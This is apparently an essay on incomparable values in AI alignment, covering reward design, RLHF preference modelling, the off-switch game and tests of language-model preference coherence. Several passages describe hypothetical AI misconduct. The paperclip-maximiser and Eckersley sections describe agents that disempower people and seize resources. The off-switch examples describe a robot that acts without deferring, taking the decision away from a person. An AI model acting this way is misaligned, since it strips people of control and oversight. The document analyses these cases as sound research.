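Wang describes how a self-driving car's planning software chooses a path. At every time step, the software takes a set of possible paths and gives each one penalties for safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use. It multiplies the penalties by weights and selects the path with the lowest total. Engineers set the weights using test scenarios. Much of the research on these planners examines how sensitive they are to the weights, and which ranges make them reliable in different driving conditions. Wang notes that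 nobody claims the weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

The weights distribute risk anyway. Suppose a self-driving car can pass a cyclist closely or wait a few seconds for more room. If the engineers put slightly more weight on progress, the car will pass closer, and every cyclist it passes will bear a little more risk so that its passengers can arrive sooner. Wang reports that some writers think the ethics of self-driving cars lies mainly in ordinary choices like this.

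The engineers can reasonably point out that the car needs some rule because there is no time for deliberation at each time step, and that testing eliminates weights that make it drive badly. But several sets of weights could pass the same tests while dividing the risk differently between cyclists and passengers, and the tests can't determine which divisions are acceptable. Perhaps several are, in which case the engineers did nothing wrong by choosing one of them, but they would need an ethical argument to know that.

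### When a value is missing from the score

A score can also fail by leaving a value out. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to navigate, use tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent system that enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. The pebble reward gives the agent no reason to protect anything except its supply of pebbles.

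In the numerical example, leaving out the second value amounts to giving the first a weight of 1. If the agent then finds an option that scores 9.6 on the first value and 0 on the second, it will choose that option over A+, giving up all 3 points on the second value to gain a tenth of a point on the first. If the two values compete for the same resources, a more capable agent will find more trades of this kind, and the score on the omitted value will keep falling.

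This is a definite mistake, because A+ is better than the new option at every permissible weight. Designers can correct it by adding the missing value to the score. Adding a value doesn't help with A and B, because the score already counts both values and still ranks two outcomes that have no ranking. So a score that includes everything people care about can still misrepresent a hard choice.

### Impossibility theorems in ethics

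*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't maximise a score that ranks every outcome. The argument starts from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and welfare. In one theorem, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, four plausible principles lead to a contradiction, as the following steps show.

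1. Population 1 is a group of people who are all equally and extremely happy.
2. Population 2 contains the same people, each slightly happier, along with a huge number of others whose lives are barely worth living. Making people happier and adding lives worth living shouldn't make things worse, so population 2 is not worse than population 1.
3. Population 3 is as large as population 2, but everyone is equally well off, at a level slightly above that of the people who were added. If enough people were added, the gain in equality makes population 3 at least as good as population 2.
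4. Population 4 is the same size as population 3 and everyone in it is slightly happier, though their lives are still barely worth living. It is better than population 3.
5. But some extremely happy population is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. If population 1 is that population, it is at least as good as population 4.

If the ranking is complete, "not worse" means "at least as good". Population 4 must then score higher than population 3, population 3 at least as high as population 2, population 2 at least as high as population 1, and population 1 at least as high as population 4. No set of numbers can meet all four conditions, because population 4 would have to score higher than itself.

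Eckersley argues that letting the system learn its goal from people would not avoid the problem, because the same conflict will appear in people's choices between pairs of outcomes. If the system turns those choices into a complete ranking, it must violate at least one of the principles. He also does not think an exchange rate will help. For example, a weighting of total against average welfare that seems sensible today could make the average almost irrelevant if the population became much larger.

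Eckersley's preferred response is to make the objective uncertain, which he does in two ways. The first is to allow gaps in the ranking. He proves that a cycle of this kind always requires at least two gaps. If only populations 1 and 2 were left unranked, the other three comparisons and transitivity would still imply that population 1 is better than population 2.

The alternative is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. If a cycle depends on n principles, at least one of them must have a probability of at least 1/n of being violated. If every probability were lower, they would add up to less than 1, leaving some chance that a complete ranking satisfied all the principles, but the theorem shows that no such ranking exists. In the example, at least one of the four principles must have at least a 25% chance of being violated.

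The second version is compatible with one correct ranking that nobody knows, which is the view of those who want a single objective with uncertainty about its content. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer gaps in the ranking to uncertainty about it. They also don't show that any of the populations are incomparable, since one of the principles might be false. Some philosophers, for example, accept the Repugnant Conclusion and so reject the principle in the last step. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a powerful system while there is so little agreement. At the least, designers who use a complete ranking should know which principle they have given up.

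Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will leave others alone unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He reasons that an agent unsure of what is right has more reason to tolerate people who may disagree with it. This has some appeal, but he doesn't prove either conjecture, and the second seems doubtful because money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any objective. An agent could be very unsure what to value and still want to control them.

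### Whether one reward is enough

The pebble collector comes from a broader argument by Silver, Sutton and colleagues that maximising reward in a complex environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel trying to avoid hunger, for example, needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. They don't regard multiple objectives as an obstacle, since a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them. According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, Sutton took a stronger position after a talk in 2015, saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

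Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted combinations exclude some good compromises, as with option C. They also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt more quickly. If people come to care more about safety and less about speed, an agent that has learned how its actions affect each can change its behaviour almost immediately, whereas an agent that has only received the total has to learn again from new rewards. Separate rewards also allow better explanations, for example that a longer route took a few seconds longer but halved the risk of a collision.

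These are good reasons to keep the rewards separate during learning, but they have little to do with incomparability. In the design that Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recommend, the agent receives several rewards and combines them with a utility function, so it still ends up with a complete ranking. The main difference is that the combining happens inside the agent, where the separate scores remain available. Someone who sees that A scores 9 and 3 while B scores 3 and 9 can at least suspect a hard choice, but not if they see only that both average 6.

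Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that several rewards can express strictly more goals than one, but note that the additional goals violate at least one of their axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that having many drives doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine them, with weights that vary with the animal's condition. But it argues that a drive such as thirst sets a minimum to reach rather than a quantity to maximise, and that no single reward can represent this. The last claim seems too strong, because a reward of 1 whenever every drive is above its minimum, and 0 otherwise, captures much of the idea. *LEMUR* (2026) still describes the reward hypothesis as a key premise of modern reinforcement learning, but warns that a single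 reward can conflate distinct criteria.

### Whether every action reveals a rate of exchange

McCay, in *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, warns that incommensurable values may be an obstacle to alignment. A commenter on the post objects that incomparability can't matter to an agent that has to act, because every action has some probability of trading one value against another. On this view, an agent that can't compare the values will be paralysed, and if it acts anyway, it must have compared them.

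Incommensurable values need not paralyze an agent, because options can often be compared even when the values behind them have no common measure. For example, an action that gains one point on the second value and has a one in a thousand chance of losing six points on the first is worth taking at every permissible weight. Even when the gains and losses are more evenly balanced, the agent can rule out any option that is worse than another. In the numerical example, this eliminates A, A- and C, and the agent can choose either A+ or B.

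The claim that acting reveals a comparison has a respectable history in economics. On the theory of revealed preference, if a shopper buys three apples and four oranges when she could have afforded five apples and two oranges, she prefers the first bundle. By the same reasoning, someone who chooses A over B must put a weight of at least 0.5 on the first value. But if she chooses B over A+ on another day, her weight must be 0.48 or less, so no single weight fits both choices. The theory implies that she made a mistake or changed her mind. If any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, she may have done neither, because she never chose the worse of two options. Wang points out that the theory assumes completeness, so it can't be used to show that people's preferences are complete.

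Her choices are better described as picking, which means taking an option without judging it to be at least as good as the alternatives. Goodman notes that if the diner choosing between pie and sorbet takes the pie, an observer who assumes complete preferences will infer that it tastes at least as good to her as the sorbet, and predict that she would also take pie with whipped cream over sorbet. If the desserts are incomparable, neither conclusion follows.

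Picking and ranking can also lead to different behaviour. An agent that uses a weight of 0.5 and already has B will swap it for A+, and will even give up as much as half a point on the first value to do so. An agent that merely picked B has no such reason to switch, and may turn down the swap even if it has to give up nothing else. A series of offers might distinguish these agents, though a single choice can't.

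The commenter also has an argument that doesn't depend on revealed preference. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that A+ and B are incomparable, but thinks there is a 1% chance that one correct weight exists, equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If incomparability gives it no reason to choose either way, it should act on the remaining 1% and choose A+, which has the higher expected total. This is a sensible way to break a deadlock, although an agent may have strong reasons for each of two incomparable options, as the student did. Even if the agent chooses A+ on this basis, it should still believe that A+ is almost certainly not better than B.

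The objection is stronger against an agent that always picks the same way. Designers might give an agent a fixed weight of 0.5 to keep its choices consistent, perhaps to protect it from money pumps, in which a series of acceptable trades leaves it worse off. Its choices would then match those of an agent that believed 0.5 was correct. But the two should respond differently to a person who prefers B to A+, because only the agent that believes in its weight has a reason to think she is wrong and argue with her.

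## What preference training learns from comparisons people cannot make

In the examples so far, a designer chose the weights that turned several values into one score. Developers of language models usually learn the score from people's choices instead, so nobody has to say how much one value is worth in terms of another. But the usual method still makes people choose between two answers when they can't rank them, and it treats every choice as evidence about a single score.

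### From choices to scores

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues describe the standard procedure in three stages.

1. Annotators (the people who supply the judgements) see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

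The second stage usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the formula. If answers X and Y have scores r(X) and r(Y), the probability that someone chooses X is:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

The probability that people choose X depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 in X's favor means people choose X about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

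Suppose three answers are related in the same way as the student's options: A+ is a slightly better version of A, while B serves a different value. People choose A+ over A 90% of the time, but they split evenly when comparing B with either A or A+. Each pair comes up equally often.

| Comparison | What people chose | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
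| B over A | 50% | 64% |

No set of scores can match all three percentages. The even splits require B to have the same score as both A+ and A, but then the predicted split between A+ and A would also be even. The best fit is a compromise in which each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A+ won 140 times, B won 100 and A won 60. B's score must lie halfway between the other two, and a gap of about 0.58 on either side gives A+ the right total, with 64 predicted wins against B and 76 against A.

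The fitted model ranks A+ over B and B over A, although people only ever ranked A+ over A. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help, because the error comes from the formula and not from a small sample. Changing the proportions changes the size of the gaps. If the two pairs that include B came up ten times as often as the other pair, the model would keep the same order but predict 53% for A+ over B, 53% for B over A, and only 57% for A+ over A.

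The third stage can turn a small gap in reward into a near-certainty. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In a common version, each answer's ideal probability after training is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If A+ and B were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, A+ ends up more than 300 times as likely as B.

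*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, notes that the Bradley-Terry assumption can fail when preferences form a cycle. People may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X because different attributes dominate different comparisons. The example has no cycle, but it breaks the same assumption. Nash learning from human feedback, one response to cycles, treats alignment as a game in which two players each offer an answer and the one people prefer wins. In the example, A is a bad choice because it loses to A+ 90% of the time, but a player can safely offer A+, B or any mixture of the two. The game therefore leaves A+ and B unranked, so learning from comparisons doesn't have to produce the extra ranking.

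The percentages alone don't show that anyone faced a hard choice. They would look the same if the annotators disagreed with each other, with half firmly preferring B to both versions of A and the other half firmly preferring both versions of A to B.

### Three readings of one choice

A single choice reveals even less. In an example of Wang's, someone chooses a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, over one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. He may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the two incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or found the choice hard at first and then formed a preference by thinking it over.

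When a man chooses a trip to Lisbon over one to Barcelona, a dataset would contain the same entry whether he preferred Lisbon all along, picked arbitrarily, or formed the preference by deliberating. A model should learn something different in each case. If he preferred Lisbon all along, a slightly better hotel in Barcelona might not change his mind, and the model can rank Lisbon higher. If he picked arbitrarily, the model can conclude only that he didn't think Lisbon was worse. If he formed the preference by deliberating, the ranking is real but new, and the model shouldn't assume that he had it before or that other people in his position will reach it.

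Asking him again may not show whether he preferred Lisbon when he first chose it. Someone who picks arbitrarily may choose Barcelona next time, but so may someone who slightly prefers Lisbon and makes a mistake. He may also pick Lisbon again out of habit. And a preference he has already formed by deliberating will look the same as one he always had.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw a related distinction among answers that express a genuine preference, answers that express a preference the annotator constructs on the spot, and answers that express no opinion at all. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. They recommend testing whether annotators answer consistently before training on their answers. In two datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority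 verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This is good evidence that inconsistent answers affect what a model learns, but inconsistency doesn't imply indifference to the question. Sartre's student might lean one way on Monday and the other on Tuesday because he cares so much about both his mother and his country. His answers would best fit what Ghafouri and colleagues call constructed preferences, where there are several legitimate ways to weigh real considerations. They recommend interpreting these with caution, and excluding or giving less weight to answers with no opinion behind them. A developer can't distinguish the two by retesting alone, since both kinds of answer can change.

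### The assistance game

Inconsistent choices also matter for machines that decide when to leave a decision to a person. In an assistance game, the machine tries to maximise a person's utility, which only the person knows. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple version in which a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

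Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 5 if she allows the action only when it is good for her, because she would switch the robot off instead of losing 6. So the robot should wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad for her.

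People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 8e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 37.5%. Sometimes we want a robot not to wait for a person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth 10 to her, waiting is worth only 10(1 − e), which is less than 10 whenever she might make a mistake. A robot that is certain what someone wants therefore has a reason to defer only if it also thinks she never chooses wrongly.

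### How a forced choice can look like a mistake

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add the learning stage to this game. The person first sends the robot a record of her choices, which the robot uses to estimate her utility. The robot then finds an alternative to the status quo and can implement it, do nothing or defer to her. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred.

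Their result about forced choices has the following steps.

1. A person judges options by two utilities. She ranks one option above another only when both utilities favour it, and otherwise finds the two incomparable.
2. If she has to choose between incomparable options, she combines the utilities with a weight. The weight varies a little from one occasion to the next.
3. She therefore sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other, although she never chooses an option that is worse on both utilities.
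4. A robot that assumes she has a single utility will interpret these reversals as mistakes. To the robot, she looks like someone who always uses the average weight but makes random errors.
5. If the robot is also certain of her utility, it will never defer to her.

In the earlier numerical example, suppose the weight she uses is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so she chooses A+ over B 60% of the time. The robot is certain that the correct weight is 0.5, which makes A+ worth 6.25 and B worth 6. It expects her to choose B 40% of the time, which makes leaving the decision to her worth 6.15, so it implements A+ without asking. If every weight in that range is permissible, the robot has taken the decision away from her even though neither choice would have been a mistake.

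Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to report that two options are incomparable, and that robots should learn several utilities from their answers. They prove that, with this change, deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting or doing nothing. But when the new option and the status quo are incomparable, this guarantee doesn't favor deferring over implementing the new option, because neither is worse than the other. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot then stays undecided and takes no action. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow from comparing utilities alone.

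Defenders of a single objective can also reply that the robot's certainty caused the problem. Suppose the robot thinks there is one correct weight, equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and that the person knows what it is. Letting her choose between A+ and B is then worth about 6.45, more than the 6.25 the robot expects from implementing A+, so it defers. But if it thinks her weight varies at random and is unrelated to the correct one, deferring is again worth only 6.15, and it implements A+ without asking. Uncertainty about a single objective therefore leaves the decision to her only while the robot believes her choices contain information about the right answer, and it may stop believing this if she often reverses them.

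Benavoli and colleagues call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because it forces annotators to choose. Standard reward models resemble the robot that is certain, since they output one number with no measure of uncertainty. But a chatbot doesn't normally decide whether to consult its user by comparing expected utilities. The result is a good reason not to build an assistant that makes this comparison using a single estimate learned from forced choices, but it applies less to the chatbots people use now.

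### How often people cannot choose

This would matter little if people could nearly always rank their options. Economists have tried to find out whether they can, but this is difficult because most experiments also force people to choose.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people to compare gambles whose payments depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. Each person made 50 comparisons, and could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or answer "I don't know". An algorithm used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, and some participants then received whichever of two new gambles it predicted they would prefer. The algorithm ignored "I don't know" answers, so people had a reason to give that answer when any other might make the estimate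 less accurate. Participants also made the same comparisons in a version that forced them to choose.

About 39% of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. They tended to answer this way when the gambles were very different, and to report ties when the gambles were more alike. This is what we'd expect if different kinds of advantage are hard to weigh against each other.

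Forcing people to choose made their answers less coherent. Forced choices violated transitivity 4% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the strict preferences people gave when they had other options. When people had ranked one gamble higher in the unforced version, they chose the other in the forced version 14% of the time. These reversals were more common in comparisons where more of the other participants answered "I don't know", with correlations of about 0.8.

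Although 98% of participants reversed at least one choice, this is limited evidence of incomplete preferences. If people reversed just 5% of their answers by accident, about 92% would do so at least once in 50 comparisons. The correlation is better evidence, because random slips wouldn't be concentrated in the same comparisons. But it doesn't rule out weak preferences, since people are also more likely to reverse a choice when the options are almost equally good.

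In *Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (2014), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues had some participants choose between real goods and let others pay a small cost to postpone the choice. Choices were generally more consistent when participants could postpone. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 35% of participants did so. They also report that 87% of participants in another experiment said they were unsure at some point, while only about 10% showed indecision in earlier experiments, so the share depends heavily on the method.

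The evidence for incomplete preferences is mixed. The economist Bouacida tried to identify every option that participants would be willing to choose from a menu, and found widespread indifference. Complete and transitive preferences explained 40% of the observed choices. Allowing incomplete preferences didn't explain any more, but letting preferences depend on the menu explained 96%. Some of what looks like incomparability may therefore be ordinary indifference, or a response to which other options are available.

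Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple decisions like the ones they studied, which is a point in favour of standard preference training. However, their participants were comparing small sums of money, and annotators may have to compare an honest answer with a kind one. Incomparability seems likely to be more common in annotators' comparisons, although experiments on gambles can't show how much more.

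### What a tie label can and cannot record

Human annotators who compare two responses for a language model's training dataset rarely have the option to say they have no preference. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) suggests this is because such an answer seems to convey nothing useful about the responses.

Some newer datasets let people rate two responses as about the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) concerns how language models should use what they remember about a user. For this paper, 87 people compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle and one or the other response being "much better" at each end. Ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on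 the "much better" ones. This makes the test cleaner, but a model could pass it and still rank the less clear pairs arbitrarily.

A tie label also helps only if the training method can use it properly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes earlier work that counted a tie as half a win for each side. If everyone in the worked example reported a tie whenever B was one of the answers, this method would turn those reports into even splits, and the fitted model would not change.

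Other methods treat a tie as a separate outcome that becomes more likely as the two scores get closer. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, adopts such a method because the plain Bradley-Terry model often gives tied pairs very different scores. This method moves the scores of tied videos closer together, which is right if the two videos are equally good.

Models that allow ties treat a tie as evidence that two answers have similar scores. This isn't right for incomparable answers, because if people prefer answer A+ to answer A but can't compare either with B, B's score can't equal both of theirs. In Rao and Kupper's model, the probability that X beats Y is p(X) / (p(X) + νp(Y)), where p is an answer's strength and ν controls how common ties are. Suppose ν is 5, people call every comparison with B a tie, and they choose A+ over A 90% of the time. The fitted model ranks A+ over B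 and B over A. It predicts that A+ and B will tie only 58% of the time, and that A+ will win 35% of the time and B 7%.

### Whether annotators can tell incomparability from doubt

Wang objects to adding a label for incomparable answers alongside the one for ties, because annotators would need to reliably tell incomparability from indifference and from uncertainty. Wang thinks a whole population can hardly be expected to do the careful conceptual work this takes, and that a small panel of experts wouldn't be representative.

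The worry about indifference seems exaggerated. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93% reported a tie and fewer than 1% answered "I don't know". The participants didn't need training in philosophy to distinguish the two answers.

Uncertainty is harder to separate. Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 200 more people and showed them symbols in place of some of the payment amounts. In the table, x and y stand for these hidden amounts.

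| Comparison (payment if not a verb, payment if a verb) | Ranked one higher | Tie | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, x) or ($14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| ($14, x) or ($8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| ($14, x) or ($14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |

People could ignore a missing amount when it made no difference, but when it did, many reasonably answered "I don't know." Their answer had nothing to do with incomparable values, so Wang is right that this label mixes incomparability with doubt. An annotator who gives it may need more information, or may know everything relevant and still be unable to choose.

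Developers can partly separate ignorance from incomparability by changing what annotators know, without asking them to make the distinction. Nielsen and Rigotti gave about 300 further participants the exact probability of each payment. About 37% still answered "I don't know" at least once, compared with 39% of the original participants, so doubt about the odds explained very little of the original result. These participants may have been unsure how much risk they were willing to take. An epistemicist would say that they had a precise attitude to risk but didn't know what it was, and no label could show otherwise.

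A similar procedure could work for language models. If an annotator can't choose between two answers, the developer could supply any missing facts and ask again, then slightly improve one answer and ask a third time. If she still can't choose, missing information and a tie become less likely explanations. She would only make ordinary comparisons, which avoids most of the conceptual work that worries Wang. But the procedure would need more comparisons, and improving a paragraph of advice by a small, definite amount is harder than adding a dollar to a gamble.

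## How current language models respond to incomparable options

Developers usually train language models partly on people's forced choices between answers, so the models might learn to rank options that people can't. Some researchers test this by giving a model an incomplete description of a person's preferences and checking whether it detects the gaps. Others make a model choose between many pairs of options and check whether its choices fit a single ranking.

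### Gaps in someone else's preferences

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested four models released in 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), GPT-OSS 120B (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) and GPT-5.2 (December). They showed each model a list of preferences and asked questions about it, usually 30 of each type. The list determined the answer to some questions but not others, and when it didn't, the correct response was to say so.

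One type of question was about bundles. Suppose someone likes pizza best, then sushi, then burgers, then tiramisu. She must prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and tiramisu, because she prefers pizza to sushi and burgers to tiramisu. But her ranking doesn't determine whether she prefers pizza and tiramisu to sushi and burgers. She might if she likes pizza far more than everything else, but not if she likes it only slightly more than sushi and hates tiramisu. Many utility functions fit her ranking, and they rank these two bundles differently, much as different permissible weights gave different rankings of A and B in the earlier numerical example.

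The models nearly always chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item. With lists of 50 items, they did this in 80% to 100% of the unanswerable cases, depending on the model and the kind of ranking, and said they couldn't decide in at most 20%. When the ranking did determine an answer, they were almost always right. In another version, one bundle held a single well-liked item and the other held several less-liked ones, sometimes more than 20. All four models chose the single item every time.

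Accepting any answer that openly stated its assumption raised no model's score by more than 17 percentage points, so strict scoring doesn't explain this result. Hosseini and colleagues also tried plain language, describing a person choosing a meal, but this didn't help. GPT-5.2 never recognised that the bundles were unranked, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in 2% of 60 cases. When the models could write code, they made no mistakes on long lists, but they got all the unanswerable bundles wrong because they wrote the best-item rule into the program.

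The models did better when an item was missing from the list. In the same plain-language test, the two models recognised between a third and a half of these cases. Noticing that a dish isn't on the list is presumably easier than working out that a complete list of dishes gives too little information about meals.

Another type of question replaced the ranking with a list of separate comparisons among 100 items. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. If no such chain connects two items, the list doesn't determine their order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the list contained 150 comparisons and any chain connecting the two items had a length of nine. The models either answered freely or chose from a menu that included "not enough information".

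| Model | Chain exists, free answer | Chain exists, menu | No chain, free answer | No chain, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

When they answered freely, the models made opposite mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always ranked the unranked pairs, mostly by counting how many other items each item beat or lost to. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B usually stopped searching too early and labelled a pair unranked when a chain connected the two items. With only 50 comparisons on the list, these two models answered both kinds of question perfectly, so they can identify unranked pairs when the chains are easy enough to find.

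The menu helped every model that had been missing gaps, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to report false gaps in about two thirds of the cases that had an answer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved without getting worse at anything. A developer who tested the menu only on unanswerable questions would see four perfect scores and miss the errors it caused on answerable ones.

These failures matter for an assistant that acts on someone's behalf, which might order the pizza and tiramisu when it should have asked. But they don't show whether the models' own preferences have gaps, because anyone can notice or miss gaps in another person's preferences, whether or not their own are complete. The person in the example may also have a complete ranking of meals that she hasn't described, and then the gap is only in what the model knows about her. Stronger systems had appeared by autumn 2026 and may make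 fewer of these mistakes.

Hosseini and colleagues also cite work on kidney allocation in which models didn't reproduce the indecision that people express about hard cases. This work comes closer to testing a model's own judgement, because the model isn't given a list of preferences to interpret.

### Whether a model's own choices fit one scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models available by early 2025, including GPT-4o. The models compared pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

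They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with its own average and spread. The fit was better for larger language models. In the largest models, cycles appeared in less than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from purely random choices. This is strong evidence that the choices had some order.

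The evidence on completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively, which they treat as a rough sign of completeness. But the shopper facing two identical tins of soup isn't decisive, and her preferences can still be complete. A model could also always pick the same one of two options without preferring it. The researchers acknowledge that an agent might not decide between some pairs, but their question didn't allow that answer.

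*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that a forced choice can be misleading evidence of a preference. In its tests on investment portfolios, most models had nearly perfect completeness, but some of them chose by position when the two portfolios were identical. On a measure of whether models treat identical portfolios alike, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) scored 0.84, while Qwen 3 14B (2025) and Gemma 4 (2026) scored close to 0. A model that favours one of two identical portfolios because of its position can hardly be said to prefer that portfolio.

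Forced choices can also produce precise exchange rates where none exist. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the value GPT-4o placed on different numbers of lives in each country, and concluded that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The curves would give a single rate even if GPT-4o had split its choices evenly between one Japanese life and any number of American lives from five to twenty. The usual method of assigning utilities has the same problem when preferences are incomplete.

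### A test for any single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether one ranking plus random noise could explain such choices. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items: choosing which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's judgements. The models answered repeatedly for every pair, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

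The test relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time. If all three options sit on one scale and the same kind of noise affects each, the gap between X and Z is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. The model should therefore choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. A lower figure is a violation, and enough violations show that the choices didn't come from one scale with this kind of noise.

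The pattern behind the small-improvement test also violates strong stochastic transitivity. In the earlier example, annotators chose A+ over A 90% of the time but split evenly between B and either version of A. That property would require them to choose A+ over B at least 90% of the time, but they did so only 50% of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young estimated the average shortfall expected if each language model had only one noisy ranking, and found that the actual shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. This remained true when they held the wording and order fixed, but the excess varied widely. It was typically about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, too small to matter in practice.

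To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of up to five rankings, drawn at random with fixed probabilities. The table gives the effective number of rankings. This is 1 if a single ranking accounts for every choice, 2 if two rankings are equally common, and about 1.4 if one accounts for 90% of choices and another for the rest. An asterisk marks a fit they flag as unreliable.

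| Model | Released | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | September 2024 | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | January 2025 | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | August 2025 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | November 2025 | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
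| Qwen 3.6 35B | April 2026 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

Human answers to the car dilemmas gave 2.6. The most common human ranking, which accounted for 59% of choices, favored sparing children and pregnant women. Another, which accounted for 26%, favored sparing doctors, executives and people who obeyed the crossing signal. Gemma 4 31B's choices were close to the first ranking and showed no sign of the second.

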